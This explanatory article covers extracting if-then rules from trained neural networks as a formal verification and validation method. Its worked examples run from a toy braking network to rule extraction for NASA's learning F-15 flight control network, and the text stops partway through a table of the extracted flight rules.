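# Neural network rule extraction as a formal method for verification and validation

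## What has to be shown about a neural network before it is trusted?

Rule extraction techniques describe a trained neural network with if-then rules that a person can read and a program can analyse. In 2005 Brian Taylor and Marjorie Darrah, who worked on NASA-funded research into the assurance of neural networks, proposed classing rule extraction as a formal method, a mathematical technique engineers use to establish that a system meets its requirements. Judging their proposal requires knowing what a network consists of and what engineers must show about it before an aircraft or a car depends on it.

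### Inside a small network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. In a feedforward network, the neurons form layers, and values move only from the inputs towards the output.

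Take an invented network that decides whether a car should brake. Its inputs are the speed *s* and the gap *g* to the car in front, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Two neurons in the middle layer compute

h₁ = ReLU(2s − g − 0.5)

h₂ = ReLU(−s + g)

and the output is y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.2. The car brakes if y is above zero. At high speed and a short gap, say s = 0.9 and g = 0.3, the first neuron gives 1.0, the second gives 0, and y is 0.8, so the car brakes. At s = 0.3 and g = 0.8 the neurons give 0 and 0.5, y is −0.7, and the car drives on.

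Nine numbers, six weights and three biases, determine everything this network does. A training procedure adjusts them step by step until the outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) distinguishes networks whose weights stay fixed after training from networks that keep learning in flight. A proof about a network holds for one set of weights, and a network that keeps learning is strictly a different function after every adjustment.

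Reviewers of ordinary software read the program line by line and trace each requirement to the lines that implement it. In a hand-written braking program, the requirement to brake when fast and close would become a line such as "if speed > 0.8 and gap < 0.4 then brake", and a reviewer could object to the 0.8. In the network, nine numbers implement the same requirement, and none of them is specifically about fast cars. The code around the weights is no more informative, because it is a loop of multiplications and additions that stays the same whether training has taught the network to brake or to accelerate. Mackall and colleagues therefore limit code verification to the network's software and exclude the training.

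In *Verification of the learned model*, the safety engineers Khlaaf and Ryan ran a commercial bug finder on the source code of YOLO, a network that recognises objects in road scenes. The tool found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and unchecked memory operations that could load incorrect but plausible weights. Fixing these faults would make the software more dependable, but none of them bears on whether the trained network recognises a pedestrian, because a network's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

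### Verification and validation

Engineers show that a system is fit for use through verification, which checks that it meets its stated requirements, and validation, which checks that the system and its requirements serve the intended use. In NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, verification means proof of compliance with each "shall" statement in the requirements, while validation means showing that the product does its job in its intended environment. Both can rely on the same tests and analyses, but they differ in what the results are compared with. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) extend validation to the requirements themselves, which can be clear and consistent and still misstate what the customer needs.

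An aircraft accident illustrates the gap. On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, and two of the 70 people on board died. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes the logic that kept the braking devices from operating in the air. The ground spoilers, panels on the wing that destroy lift, could extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers needed both shock absorbers compressed. The crew landed fast, in a tailwind, banked to the right. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the spoilers and reversers stayed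 locked, and the pilots could not override the lock. When the devices deployed, the remaining 1,275 metres of wet runway were not enough for the aircraft to stop.

The logic did what its designers had specified, so an engineer checking it against the two conditions would have passed it. On that runway, however, the conditions were a poor definition of being on the ground. Ladkin (1996), a computer scientist who studied the accident, suggested that the requirements might have been at fault. But the commission attributed the accident primarily to the crew's decisions and called the design a contributing factor. Ladkin also reports an analysis in which Clive Leyman, an engineer who had worked on the A320's landing gear, concluded that the aircraft would probably have overrun the runway even without aquaplaning.

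Ladkin draws a lesson that applies to any technique for checking systems. An engineer can in principle prove that a design satisfies its requirements, with a computer checking the proof, but no comparable test settles whether the requirements leave out something that matters. For that, engineers have checklists, experience and review by people who know the application. A readable set of rules might conceivably help with either task, because a program could check the rules and an expert reading them could notice that something is missing.

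### Why passing tests is not enough

Pullum writes in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* that the definitions of verification and validation do not change when a system contains a neural network, but that the work becomes harder. Often nobody can define the right output for every input, and engineers surveyed by Ishikawa and Yoshioka in 2019 named this among the main difficulties of machine learning. They also named uncertainty about untested inputs, since a slight change in an input can radically alter the output.

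The usual evidence for a trained network is its performance on test data, which are examples held back from training. Mackall and colleagues recommend comparing the network's outputs with the desired values and recording the minimum, maximum and average error. These figures describe only the tested inputs. A requirement such as "the car always brakes when it is fast and close" covers every input of that kind, and there are infinitely many inputs between any two that were tested.

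The braking network is small enough to show how a false rule can pass its tests. From here on, a rule is a statement of the form "if the input meets condition A, the output meets condition B", and it is true of a network only if no input breaks it. One such rule is "if s is at least 0.5 and g is at most 0.4, the car brakes". The car does brake in three tests, at (0.5, 0.2), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.4). But at s = 0.5 and g = 0.4 the first neuron gives 0.1, y is −0.1, and the car does not brake. That input is a counterexample, a specific case that breaks the rule. The counterexamples fill a small triangle in one corner of the region the rule covers and take up about one eightieth of that region. A tester who drew a hundred inputs at random from the region would miss the triangle about 28% of the time and report that the false rule had passed every test.

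A short argument proves the narrower rule "if s is at least 0.8 and g is at most 0.4, the car brakes". Under those conditions, 2s − g − 0.5 is at least 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7, so h₁ is at least 0.7. The gap is smaller than the speed, so h₂ is zero. Hence y is at least 0.5 for every such input, including those that are never tested.

### Formal methods

That argument is a small example of a formal method. *Verification by model checking*, a textbook chapter by Michael Huth and Mark Ryan, divides formal verification into three parts, a division that is adequate here even if a particular standard words it differently. The first part is a framework for modelling the system, which means describing it mathematically. The second is a precise language for properties, which are statements about behaviour that engineers check the system against. The third is a method for establishing whether the model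 satisfies the property. In the braking example, the three formulas were the model, the rule was the property, and the method was a few lines of arithmetic.

The second part already rules out a lot, because a formal analysis can prove only what someone has stated. Khlaaf and Ryan point out that nobody can write constraints that define what a self-driving car's camera system should perceive.

Two kinds of analysis recur throughout the subject, and a traffic-light controller can illustrate both. One is model checking, the automatic, exhaustive checking of a property over all states or runs of a model. A state of a two-light crossing might record the colour of each light and whose turn it is. Brown University's *CS1950Y Lecture 17* (2018) describes a checker that starts from the initial state and follows every possible step until it has covered all the states it can reach. When a property fails,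 the checker returns the run that breaks it. *A traffic light controller*, a tutorial for the model checker SMV, works through a junction with lights for northbound, southbound and eastbound traffic and an internal lock that should keep the eastbound light red while either of the others is green. The checker finds a run in which the south light goes off in the same step as the north light comes on. The code for the south light clears the lock, so the east light can turn green while northbound cars also have a green light. After this is fixed, the checker finds that a northbound car could wait forever, which violates a second property. If the north and south lights go off together, neither piece of code releases the lock, and the junction freezes. After another fix all the properties hold, assuming that no driver sits at a green light forever. The checker does not check this assumption, and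 the tutorial warns that if such an assumption is false, the results that depend on it are invalid.

Theorem proving means deriving a property by logical steps, each of which a computer checks. The Rodin Handbook's *Building the Model* describes a simpler controller, with one light for cars and one for pedestrians, which must never show "go" at the same time. Both start at "stop", so the requirement holds initially. The engineer then has to prove, for each event that changes a light, that if the requirement held before the event, it still holds afterwards. In the first version, two of these proofs cannot succeed because either light can switch to "go" whatever the other shows. If the engineer allows the pedestrian light to turn to "go" only while the cars have "stop", the proof for that event is immediate. A matching condition on the car light completes the argument. The proof doesn't require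 listing the system's states, and the same form of reasoning works for systems with infinitely many. However, Huth and Ryan note that proof-based methods typically need guidance and expertise from the user. In the handbook, a model checker run on the faulty version finds a violation without such guidance.

An analysis of either kind is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every property of the kind it handles. Random testing that ends in a verdict of "true" is unsound, as the hundred lucky draws showed. A program that answered "undecided" to every question would be sound but useless. Other analyses prove many true properties and leave others undecided. Analyses of networks often use solvers, which are programs that search for values satisfying a set of constraints or prove that there are none. A solver could search for values of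 *s* and *g* that meet the conditions of the wider braking rule while y is zero or less, and return the counterexample above. For the narrower rule, it could prove that no counterexample exists.

### Rules, surrogates and two ways of scoring them

Rule extraction describes a trained network as a set of rules, a decision tree (a branching sequence of yes-or-no questions) or an automaton (a machine that moves between a limited number of states). The description is called a surrogate when engineers analyse or use it in place of the network. One measure of a rule set is its coverage, the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies. If inputs are spread evenly over the square of possible speeds and gaps, the true braking rule covers 8% of them and the false one 20%. Widening a rule raises its coverage but also adds inputs on which it could be wrong.

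Two other measures, fidelity and accuracy, are easy to confuse. Fidelity is the share of tested inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same output. Accuracy is the share of tested inputs on which a model, either the network or the surrogate, gives the correct answer. The invented table below compares a poor braking network with two surrogates, P and Q, on ten inputs.

| Input | Correct answer | Network | Surrogate P | Surrogate Q |
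|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | brake | brake | go | brake |
| 2 | brake | go | go | brake |
| 3 | brake | go | go | brake |
| 4 | brake | brake | brake | brake |
| 5 | brake | go | go | brake |
| 6 | go | go | go | go |
| 7 | go | brake | brake | go |
| 8 | go | go | go | go |
| 9 | go | brake | brake | go |
| 10 | go | go | go | brake |
| **Accuracy** | | 50% | 40% | 90% |
| **Fidelity** | | | 90% | 40% |

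P differs from the network only on input 1. It reproduces all five of the network's mistakes and adds one of its own, so its fidelity is high but its accuracy is low. Q is correct on every input except input 10, so it disagrees with the network on six of the ten inputs, the five that the network gets wrong and input 10.

The two scores differ this much only because the network is inaccurate. If the network's accuracy is *a* and the surrogate's fidelity is *f*, the surrogate's accuracy on the same inputs cannot fall below *a* + *f* − 1, since the surrogate can err only where the network errs or where the two disagree. For P the bound is 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.4, which equals its accuracy. If a network is right 95% of the time, a surrogate with 90% fidelity is right at least 85% of the time.

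Which score matters depends on what the surrogate is for. Q is the better choice for someone who plans to replace the network with the rules. But it would mislead someone verifying the network, because its sensible-looking rules hide five faults in the system that will drive the car. P exposes those faults, but it misrepresents the network on input 1, and matching the network on nine of ten tested inputs doesn't prove that it would match on an eleventh.

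## How are if-then rules read out of a trained network?

If every input to a network is a yes-or-no value, a finite set of if-then rules can describe the network exactly, with one rule for each combination of inputs. With 20 inputs, that takes about a million rules. More general rules, which mention only some of the inputs, would shorten the list, but they are hard to find. As Craven explains in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), a rule can require an input to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, so there are 3ⁿ possible conditions for *n* inputs, or about 3.5 billion for 20. A complete list is impossible for continuous inputs such as speed and distance. Extraction methods look for useful rules without searching every possibility, and most of them accept some errors to do so.

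### How far a method looks inside

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, classified the methods by their "translucency", meaning how far they look inside the network. Decompositional methods write rules for when each neuron is active, then chain these rules together from the inputs to the output. Pedagogical methods run many inputs through the network and fit rules using only those inputs and the resulting outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches. On the braking network, a decompositional method would start from the weights of h₁ and h₂, whereas a pedagogical method would run pairs of speed and gap through the network.

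According to Duch's overview *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, the survey also compared methods by the kinds of rule they produce, the quality of those rules, the computation needed, and any special training the network must have had. The boundaries between the classes are not sharp. Craven puts the M-of-N method among the neuron-by-neuron ones, while Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik call it eclectic in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Tickle, Andrews and colleagues noted in *Truth will come to light* (1998) that most of the early work concerned feedforward networks. For networks that process sequences, the extracted description is often an automaton.

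### M-of-N: grouping a neuron's weights

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) extracted rules from networks that were initially built from rules. Textbook rules about DNA set the initial connections and weights, training corrected the weights, and extraction turned the trained network back into rules. Their method assumes that each trained neuron is practically either on, with an output near 1, or off, with an output near 0. Each neuron can then be described by the combinations of inputs that push its weighted sum over a threshold.

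Suppose a neuron has six yes-or-no inputs, A to F, with weights 6, 6, 6, 1, 1 and 1, and fires when the sum exceeds 10. Any two of A, B and C give at least 12, so the neuron fires. One of them together with D, E and F gives only 9, so it doesn't. Earlier methods, which searched for sets of weights large enough to exceed the threshold, would return three rules for this neuron: "A and B", "A and C", and "B and C". A single M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions hold, can replace all three: "if at least two of A, B and C are on, the neuron fires". For a neuron that fires when at least five of its ten equally weighted inputs are on, one M-of-N rule replaces 252 "and" rules.

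Real weights are less tidy, so suppose that training has left 6.1, 6.0, 5.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. The method then has six steps:

1. Group similar weights. The algorithm keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other, which here leaves a group of large weights and a group of small ones.
2. Replace every weight by its group's average, giving 6, 6, 6, 1, 1 and 1.
3. Drop groups that make no difference. The small weights add at most 3. They cannot lift a single 6 over the threshold, and two 6s exceed it without them.
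4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases, which set the thresholds, in case the earlier steps have changed when neurons fire. In this example they haven't.
5. Write the neuron as a weighted rule: it fires if 6 times the number of active inputs among A, B and C exceeds 10.
6. Remove the arithmetic where possible, which gives "at least two of A, B and C".

The rule is true of this neuron for all 64 combinations of inputs, with either the original or the averaged weights. That depends on step 3, for which Towell and Shavlik used two tests. The first is the calculation above. The second switches off each group in turn on the training examples and drops any group whose absence never changes whether the neuron fires. If the three small weights were 1.5 instead of 1, one large weight and all three small ones would add up to 10.5, and the neuron would fire. If no training example contained that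 combination, the second test would still drop the small group, and the resulting rule would match the neuron on every training example but be false for three of the 64 possible inputs.

Towell and Shavlik tried the method on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, from 106 example sequences. M-of-N reduced a network with about 3,000 connections to nine rules. Five of the nine kept numerical weights because step 6 could not simplify them enough, and Towell and Shavlik called the set "somewhat murky". The rules agreed with the network on 99% of the training examples. The second problem was to find the points where cells cut and rejoin genetic sequences, and there the rules agreed with the network 93% of the time. A search for sufficient sets of weights produced more than 300 rules for each problem,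 and those rules agreed with the network 86% to 87% of the time.

These fidelity figures were measured on the network's training examples, and they don't show how rarely the rules reproduced its mistakes. When the network was wrong, the M-of-N rules gave the same answer only 10% of the time on promoters and 31% on the other problem. Towell and Shavlik had reason to welcome this, because they wanted good rules about DNA, and on one problem the rules were more accurate than the network. But an engineer using the rules to look for faults in the network would have missed most of those mistakes.

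The method also depends on neurons being either on or off. In the braking network, h₁ can take any value from 0 to 1.5, so a rule for when it is "on" would lose information the output depends on. Craven adds that networks often spread one concept over many neurons, which makes separate descriptions of each neuron long and hard to interpret.

### TREPAN: learning a tree from the network's answers

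In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik present TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to predict a network's output. TREPAN uses only the network's answers to queries and doesn't examine its neurons, so it needs no assumptions about them and also works on other kinds of model.

TREPAN first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers. It then splits the data with a question, splits each part with another question, and so on. Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of examples as they go deeper, because each question divides what is left. If too few examples reach a branching point, TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy every condition leading to it and runs them through the network. In the experiments in Craven's thesis, TREPAN used at least 10,000 examples to choose each question. The generated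 inputs imitate the training data feature by feature, so the tree describes the network best where real inputs are likely to fall. TREPAN chooses the questions that best separate the network's different outputs, and these can be of the M-of-N type.

The order of growth follows a simple formula. For each unfinished point N in the tree, TREPAN computes

priority(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)),

where reach is the share of examples that arrive at the point, and fidelity is the share of those on which tree and network agree. A point that 40% of examples reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.04. A point that 5% reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.025 and has to wait. This is sensible for explaining typical behaviour with a small tree. For safety work it can be the wrong order, since the tree may reach its size limit while it is still no better than a coin toss in a rare situation.

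Craven tested TREPAN on six classification problems, including diagnosing heart disease and predicting the party of members of the US House of Representatives from their votes. Fidelity on examples held back from the extraction ranged from 89.1% to 96.8%, and the trees contained 9 to 26 questions on average. The trees for the promoter problem had about 12 questions but referred to input features about 105 times, because one M-of-N question can list many conditions. On the heart data, the extracted trees were right 83.2% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the networks and 74.6% for trees learned directly from the data by C4.5, a standard program. This is a good result for someone who wants a readable replacement for the network.

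The braking network makes it easier to judge what a fidelity of about 90% means for verification. When speed is plotted against gap, two slanted lines separate "brake" from "go". A tree that compares speed or gap with fixed values can only have horizontal and vertical boundaries, so it approximates the slanted lines with a staircase, and no finite number of steps matches them exactly. The simplest approximation is a tree that tests only whether the speed is above 0.6. If inputs are spread evenly, this tree agrees with the network on about 87% of them, even though it ignores the gap to the car in front.

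### ECLAIRE: using the layers of a deep network

Neuron-by-neuron methods work poorly on deep networks, which have several hidden layers. Suppose a rule about the last hidden layer has three conditions, and each condition takes four rules to describe in terms of the previous layer. Taking every combination of one rule per condition gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and the multiplication repeats at the next layer. ECLAIRE, an algorithm that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this multiplication by treating the three conditions as a unit.

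The algorithm runs the training examples through the network and records the activity of every hidden layer along with the final output. For each layer, it learns rules that predict the network's output from that layer's activity. It then marks which examples satisfy the whole "if" part of each rule and learns new rules that predict this from the original inputs. Each new rule has the same conclusion as the rule it replaces. The final set combines the new rules from all the layers. With a suitable rule-learning program, the running time grows polynomially with the size of the network and the data.

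Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested a pedagogical method that ran the same rule-learning program on only the network's inputs and outputs. The table gives average test results from that comparison.

| Task | ECLAIRE: fidelity | ECLAIRE: rules | Inputs and outputs only: fidelity | Inputs and outputs only: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial puzzle (XOR) | 91.4% | 87 | 53.0% | 1 |
| Breast cancer, molecular subtype | 94.7% | 48 | 93.0% | 22 |
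| Breast cancer, tissue subtype | 89.4% | 30 | 89.3% | 13 |
| Particle physics (MAGIC) | 87.4% | 396 | 85.4% | 58 |
| Particle physics (MiniBooNE) | 94.6% | 1,485 | 94.1% | 151 |
| Letter recognition | 55.7% | 1,219 | 60.3% | 468 |

Looking inside the network helped greatly on the artificial puzzle, where two inputs determine the answer together but neither is informative alone. On the cancer and physics tasks, it gained at most two percentage points and needed two to ten times as many rules. ECLAIRE matched the network little more than half the time when it had to tell 26 letters apart. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that, with so many classes, each intermediate condition holds for too few examples to learn from. Even the good results are hard to use for review, because few people would read 1,485 rules, although a set of fewer than 50 is easy to inspect.

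A single ECLAIRE rule can also mislead reviewers, because several rules can apply to the same input and reach different conclusions. In that case, the majority wins. If no rule applies, the set gives a default answer. So even when a rule that concludes "brake" applies, the surrogate may give a different answer, and so may the network. Other methods, such as validity interval analysis, test a proposed rule against the network for all the inputs the rule covers.

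M-of-N, TREPAN and ECLAIRE were tested on networks that are tiny by current standards. The largest ECLAIRE network had five hidden layers, with between 8 and 128 neurons in each. None of the experiments used a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer's attention layers combine information from different positions in a text, and a rule can describe a single feature of such a layer. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to accompany something recognisable in the text. A made-up example of a rule is "if the word 'not' is among the last five words, this feature is active". That rule describes a value inside the model. The model's output also depends on other features and on later layers, so even a perfect set of rules for one feature would not be a surrogate for the model.

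### Łukasiewicz networks: when a neuron is a formula

A different approach is to restrict the network before training so that its neurons can be read as logic. Leandro's *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, from September 2026, uses a logic in which a statement can be partly true, with a value anywhere from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Its basic operations are

not x = 1 − x

x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)

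x or y = min(1, x + y)

These agree with ordinary logic on the values 0 and 1. Results for values in between can be surprising; for example, the "and" of two half-true statements is 0.

Each neuron in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, and cuts off the result below 0 and above 1. If the weights are all −1, 0 or 1 and the bias has the right value, the neuron computes one of these operations exactly. With two inputs of weight 1, a bias of −1 gives x + y − 1, cut off at 0, which is "x and y". A bias of 0 gives "x or y". In general, a neuron with *p* inputs of weight 1 and *n* of weight −1 is an "and" if its bias is 1 − *p* and an "or" if its bias is *n*, with "not" applied to the inputs of negative weight. If every neuron fits one of these two patterns, substituting the neurons' formulas into one another gives a formula that is exactly equal to the whole network.

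Whole-number weights alone do not guarantee this. A neuron with three inputs of weight 1 and a bias of −1 fits neither pattern, because those need a bias of −2 or 0. On yes-or-no inputs it computes "at least two of three". Leandro's procedure splits such a neuron into two two-input neurons, choosing the split that matches it most closely. One candidate is "(x or y) and z", which is wrong when x and y are on and z is off. Another is "(x and y) or z", which is wrong when only z is on. Each differs from the neuron on one of the eight possible inputs, so the extracted formula is approximate. Leandro measures closeness as e raised to minus the average error, which gives about 0.88 here, compared with 1 for an exact match.

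Leandro also extended the design to deeper networks by adding shortcuts, connections that add a layer's input to its output. The neurons where the two paths meet always have two inputs of weight 1, so they are exact whenever their bias after training is −1 or 0. The neurons inside the layers may still need approximation.

Training a network into this form is difficult. Leandro compared three training methods on six small benchmarks, with ten trials for each combination. Two of the methods always produced whole-number weights but could leave neurons that fit neither pattern. The third reached whole numbers in all ten trials on one benchmark and in none on another. Leandro counts only one extracted formula as fully exact. It comes from an artificial benchmark called MONK-3 and assigns a figure to the target class if the figure has neither a certain body shape nor a certain jacket colour. Because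 the formula matches its network exactly, it misclassifies the same 2.8% of test cases.

The restrictions on weights reduce performance. Average accuracy ranged from 47% to 71%, depending on the benchmark and training method. However, one trial on heart disease produced a formula that used five of 22 inputs and correctly classified 85% of 61 unseen patients. All the experiments involved yes-or-no classification, and the training method that produced the exact formula becomes impractical for very large networks.

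### Learned circuits with a proof for every graph

In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (November 2026) went further and proved that extracted formulas were equal to a specification. Their networks answer questions about family trees and graphs. A graph here is a set of coloured points joined by one-way arrows, and a typical question is whether a path of at most six arrows leads from point x to point y. The same small circuit of neurons processes every point or pair of points, and fixed operations combine the results, for example by taking a maximum or counting up to eight. Between rounds of processing, the circuit stores only +1 and −1. It has the same number of weights for a graph with ten points as for one with ten million, which makes it possible to prove results about graphs of every size.

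In the first of the proof's two parts, a program derives a formula from the circuit. It divides all possible inputs into cases and calculates, for each case, an interval that must contain the circuit's final value, rounding outwards so that the interval includes every possible value. In a circuit that had learned to recognise whether a person has a father in the family tree, the interval lay at about −8.44 for people without one and 15.39 for people with one. Since a value of zero or more means "yes", the circuit's answer matches the formula "there is someone who is x's father" in every family tree the specification allows.

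Next, the program compares the extracted formula with the target formula. If two formulas of the permitted kinds about relations disagree on a large graph, they also disagree on a small graph containing only the points involved in the disagreement. The program can therefore determine whether they agree on all finite graphs by checking a finite number of small ones. For questions about counting, it similarly checks numbers up to the largest one that affects the answer.

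Hara and Watanabe ran training ten times on each of 14 tasks. The program proved the circuit equal to its target in 74 of 100 attempts on the ten main tasks and in 22 of 40 on four auxiliary tasks, whose circuits served as building blocks for others. Two of the ten attempts at the six-arrow question succeeded. The first successful circuit computed "y is within four arrows of x, or some point z is within two arrows of x and y is within four arrows of z". The specification combined the two stretches in the opposite order, but the proof showed that the formulas agree on every finite graph in the domain. The checker found counterexamples in the eight failed attempts, although the ten circuits together answered 97.6% of the test questions correctly.

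The extracted formulas of two other circuits revealed a fault that testing had missed. The circuits had learned to recognise points with exactly one or exactly two outgoing arrows, and they made no errors on the validation and test data. But their formulas also required the graph to contain at least one point that was not red, so both circuits give wrong answers on a graph with only red points. Hara and Watanabe found the fault by reading the formulas, after the automatic comparison had ended inconclusively.

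The comparison ended that way in 26 of the 44 unsuccessful attempts, because the program couldn't handle the kinds of formulas involved. At least one of those circuits was correct, so the analysis is sound but not complete for everything the circuits can express. The raw formulas can also be very long, and one had 355,428 characters before simplification reduced it to a short rule.

Hara and Watanabe fixed much of the design in advance, including the available operations, the number of processing rounds and the earlier circuits that each new one could use. Within a single call, the circuit amounts to one hidden layer. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and a rounding error could matter when a value is close to zero. Most importantly, the checker already has the target formula, and no such formula exists for a camera system, as Khlaaf and Ryan pointed out.

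In a separate experiment, Hara and Watanabe tested the effect of giving the checker less information. They trained circuits on two simple tasks, reversing every arrow in a graph and making every arrow run both ways. One checker tested only general properties, such as whether the answer for x and y matched the answer for y and x in the second task. When its feedback was used in training, it accepted all ten circuits for each task, although four were wrong on the first task and eight on the second. It would also have accepted a circuit that gives the same answer for every pair of points.

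## What did extracted rules show the reviewers of NASA's F-15 network?

Unlike the circuits Hara and Watanabe checked, the neural network that engineers reviewed for a NASA research aircraft in the early 2000s kept learning during flight. Hara and Watanabe also had a formula to check each circuit against, but nobody could write down in advance exactly what the NASA network should learn.

The aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 fighter. NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) describes a project of the same name that aimed to help pilots keep control and land after a major system failure or combat damage. A secondary goal was to develop ways to verify and validate neural networks for flight-critical use. Brian Taylor and Marjorie Darrah worked on this at the Institute for Scientific Research, a NASA partner in West Virginia.

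### A network that corrects another network

A flight controller needs stability and control derivatives, which are figures for how the aircraft responds, such as how strongly the nose pitches when the tail surfaces move by one degree. In the first version of the F-15 system, a network with fixed weights supplied derivatives learned from wind-tunnel data, while a separate program estimated the actual derivatives from the aircraft's movements. A second network, which could learn, stored the differences between the two so that it could reuse them as corrections when the aircraft returned to similar conditions. The engineers planned to feed the corrected derivatives to the controller, which would adjust how it moved the control surfaces.

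The fixed network contained a real mistake for the learning network to correct. Williams explains in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that its developers had trained it on data for square engine nozzles, although the test aircraft had round ones. They realised this only after test flights in 1999, in which the aircraft handled poorly in pitch. When the project resumed in 2001, the team decided not to retrain the fixed network so that they could test whether the rest of the system could compensate for the mistake.

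The nozzle mistake also shows a limit of rule extraction. Perfectly faithful rules from the fixed network would have reproduced the square-nozzle figures, so a reviewer could have caught the mistake only by knowing roughly what the round-nozzle figures should be.

The learning network flew in the summer of 2003. The aircraft recorded the network's corrections and transmitted them to the ground, but the controller did not use them. During a 15-second automatic manoeuvre at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, the network began to correct one of the pitch derivatives after about four seconds. Williams later entered corrections from flight into a simulation, and the predicted pitch handling improved from the second-best level on a standard scale to the best. This is evidence that the system could learn something useful, although no pilot had yet depended on what it learned.

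### Cells around reference points

The learning network was a dynamic cell structure. Each of its neurons is a reference point in the space of possible inputs, and the neuron's cell contains all the inputs closer to it than to any other reference point. According to Mackall and colleagues, the network finds the neuron closest to the current input and outputs what that neuron represents.

In an invented example with two input variables, each scaled from 0 to 1, neuron A is at (0.2, 0.2) and neuron B is at (0.8, 0.6). The input (0.4, 0.5) belongs to A's cell because its squared distance is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13 to A and 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.17 to B.

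Learning moves the reference points. When an input *v* arrives, the closest neuron, at position *w*, moves a fraction ε of the way towards it:

new *w* = *w* + ε(*v* − *w*)

Neighbouring neurons also move, by a separate fraction. For each input, the network links the closest and second-closest neurons as neighbours, while unused links weaken and disappear. The network can also add neurons, which creates new cells.

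If ε is 0.1 for the closest neuron and 0.01 for its neighbour, the input (0.4, 0.5) moves A to (0.22, 0.23) and B to (0.796, 0.599). Both moves are small, but the input (0.51, 0.4), which was closer to B, is now closer to A. An engineer who tested that input before take-off would have recorded B's output, which would be out of date after one learning step.

Ordinary certification assumes that the product in service is the one the engineers tested, so it does not work for a network that keeps learning after deployment. Mackall and colleagues point out that engineers can calculate the expected output of a network with fixed weights within an acceptable margin of error. But the state of a dynamic cell structure after an hour of flight depends on what happened during that hour, including any failures that nobody simulated. In *Verification and validation of neural networks*, Taylor, Darrah and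 Moats (2003) observed that neural networks did not fit existing practices for developing and certifying software.

### One box for each cell

In 2004, Darrah, Taylor and Skias, in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks Used in a Safety Critical Application*, presented an algorithm for turning the cells into if-then rules. They adapted it from a method for another type of network that also has neurons with a position in the input space. It has four steps:

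1. Train the network and record which neuron is closest to each training input.
2. Group the inputs that share a closest neuron.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each variable in each group.
4. Write one rule per cell, which applies when every input variable lies within its range.

A rule's conclusion is a category if the network classifies inputs, or a range for each output if it computes numbers. Each rule replaces a cell with the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the cell's training inputs.

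Darrah and colleagues first tried this on a standard set of measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. One rule classified a flower as *Iris virginica* if its sepals were 5.6 to 7.9 cm long and 2.2 to 3.8 cm wide, and its petals 4.8 to 6.9 cm long and 1.4 to 2.5 cm wide. They divided the flowers at random into five groups of 30 and tested on each group in turn, after training the network and extracting rules on the other four. The rules agreed with the network 82% of the time, which corresponds to 27 disagreements. That fidelity is low for such an easy problem, and lower than TREPAN achieved on any of Craven's six tasks.

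Such disagreements can arise because the rules describe boxes, while the boundary between two cells can slant. With A and B in their original positions, an input (x, y) is closer to A, and the network assigns it to A, whenever 3x + 2y is less than 2.3. Suppose A's training inputs are (0.1, 0.1), (0.5, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.5). Its box then runs from 0.1 to 0.5 in both directions. The corner (0.5, 0.5) is inside this box, so the rule assigns it to A, but 3x + 2y is 2.5 there and the network assigns it to B. The rule also misses some inputs that the network assigns to A, such as (0.05, 0.9), which is outside the box.

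Boxes are least reliable near the edges of cells, where Mackall and colleagues thought checking mattered most. They called it critical to test points there to make sure that the network selects the right neuron, and they recommended looking at whole boundaries instead of just corners and midpoints.

### The flight rules

The next data came from an F-15 simulator at West Virginia University and had seven input variables and 26 outputs. The outputs were split among five networks. Two covered forces on the aircraft, and three covered the moments that make it pitch, roll and yaw. The table gives rounded versions of three rules that Darrah and colleagues printed from the pitch network. The first four rows are the conditions, and the rest are the conclusions.

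| Variable | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (Mach) | 0.7393 to 0.7738 | 0.7740 to 0.7895 | 0.7846 to 0.8178 |
| Altitude (feet) | 20,271 to 21,234 | 19,860 to 20,264 | 19,206 to 19,999 |
| Angle of attack (degrees) | 2.151 to 2.462 | 1.832 to 2.141 | 1.255 to 1.831 |
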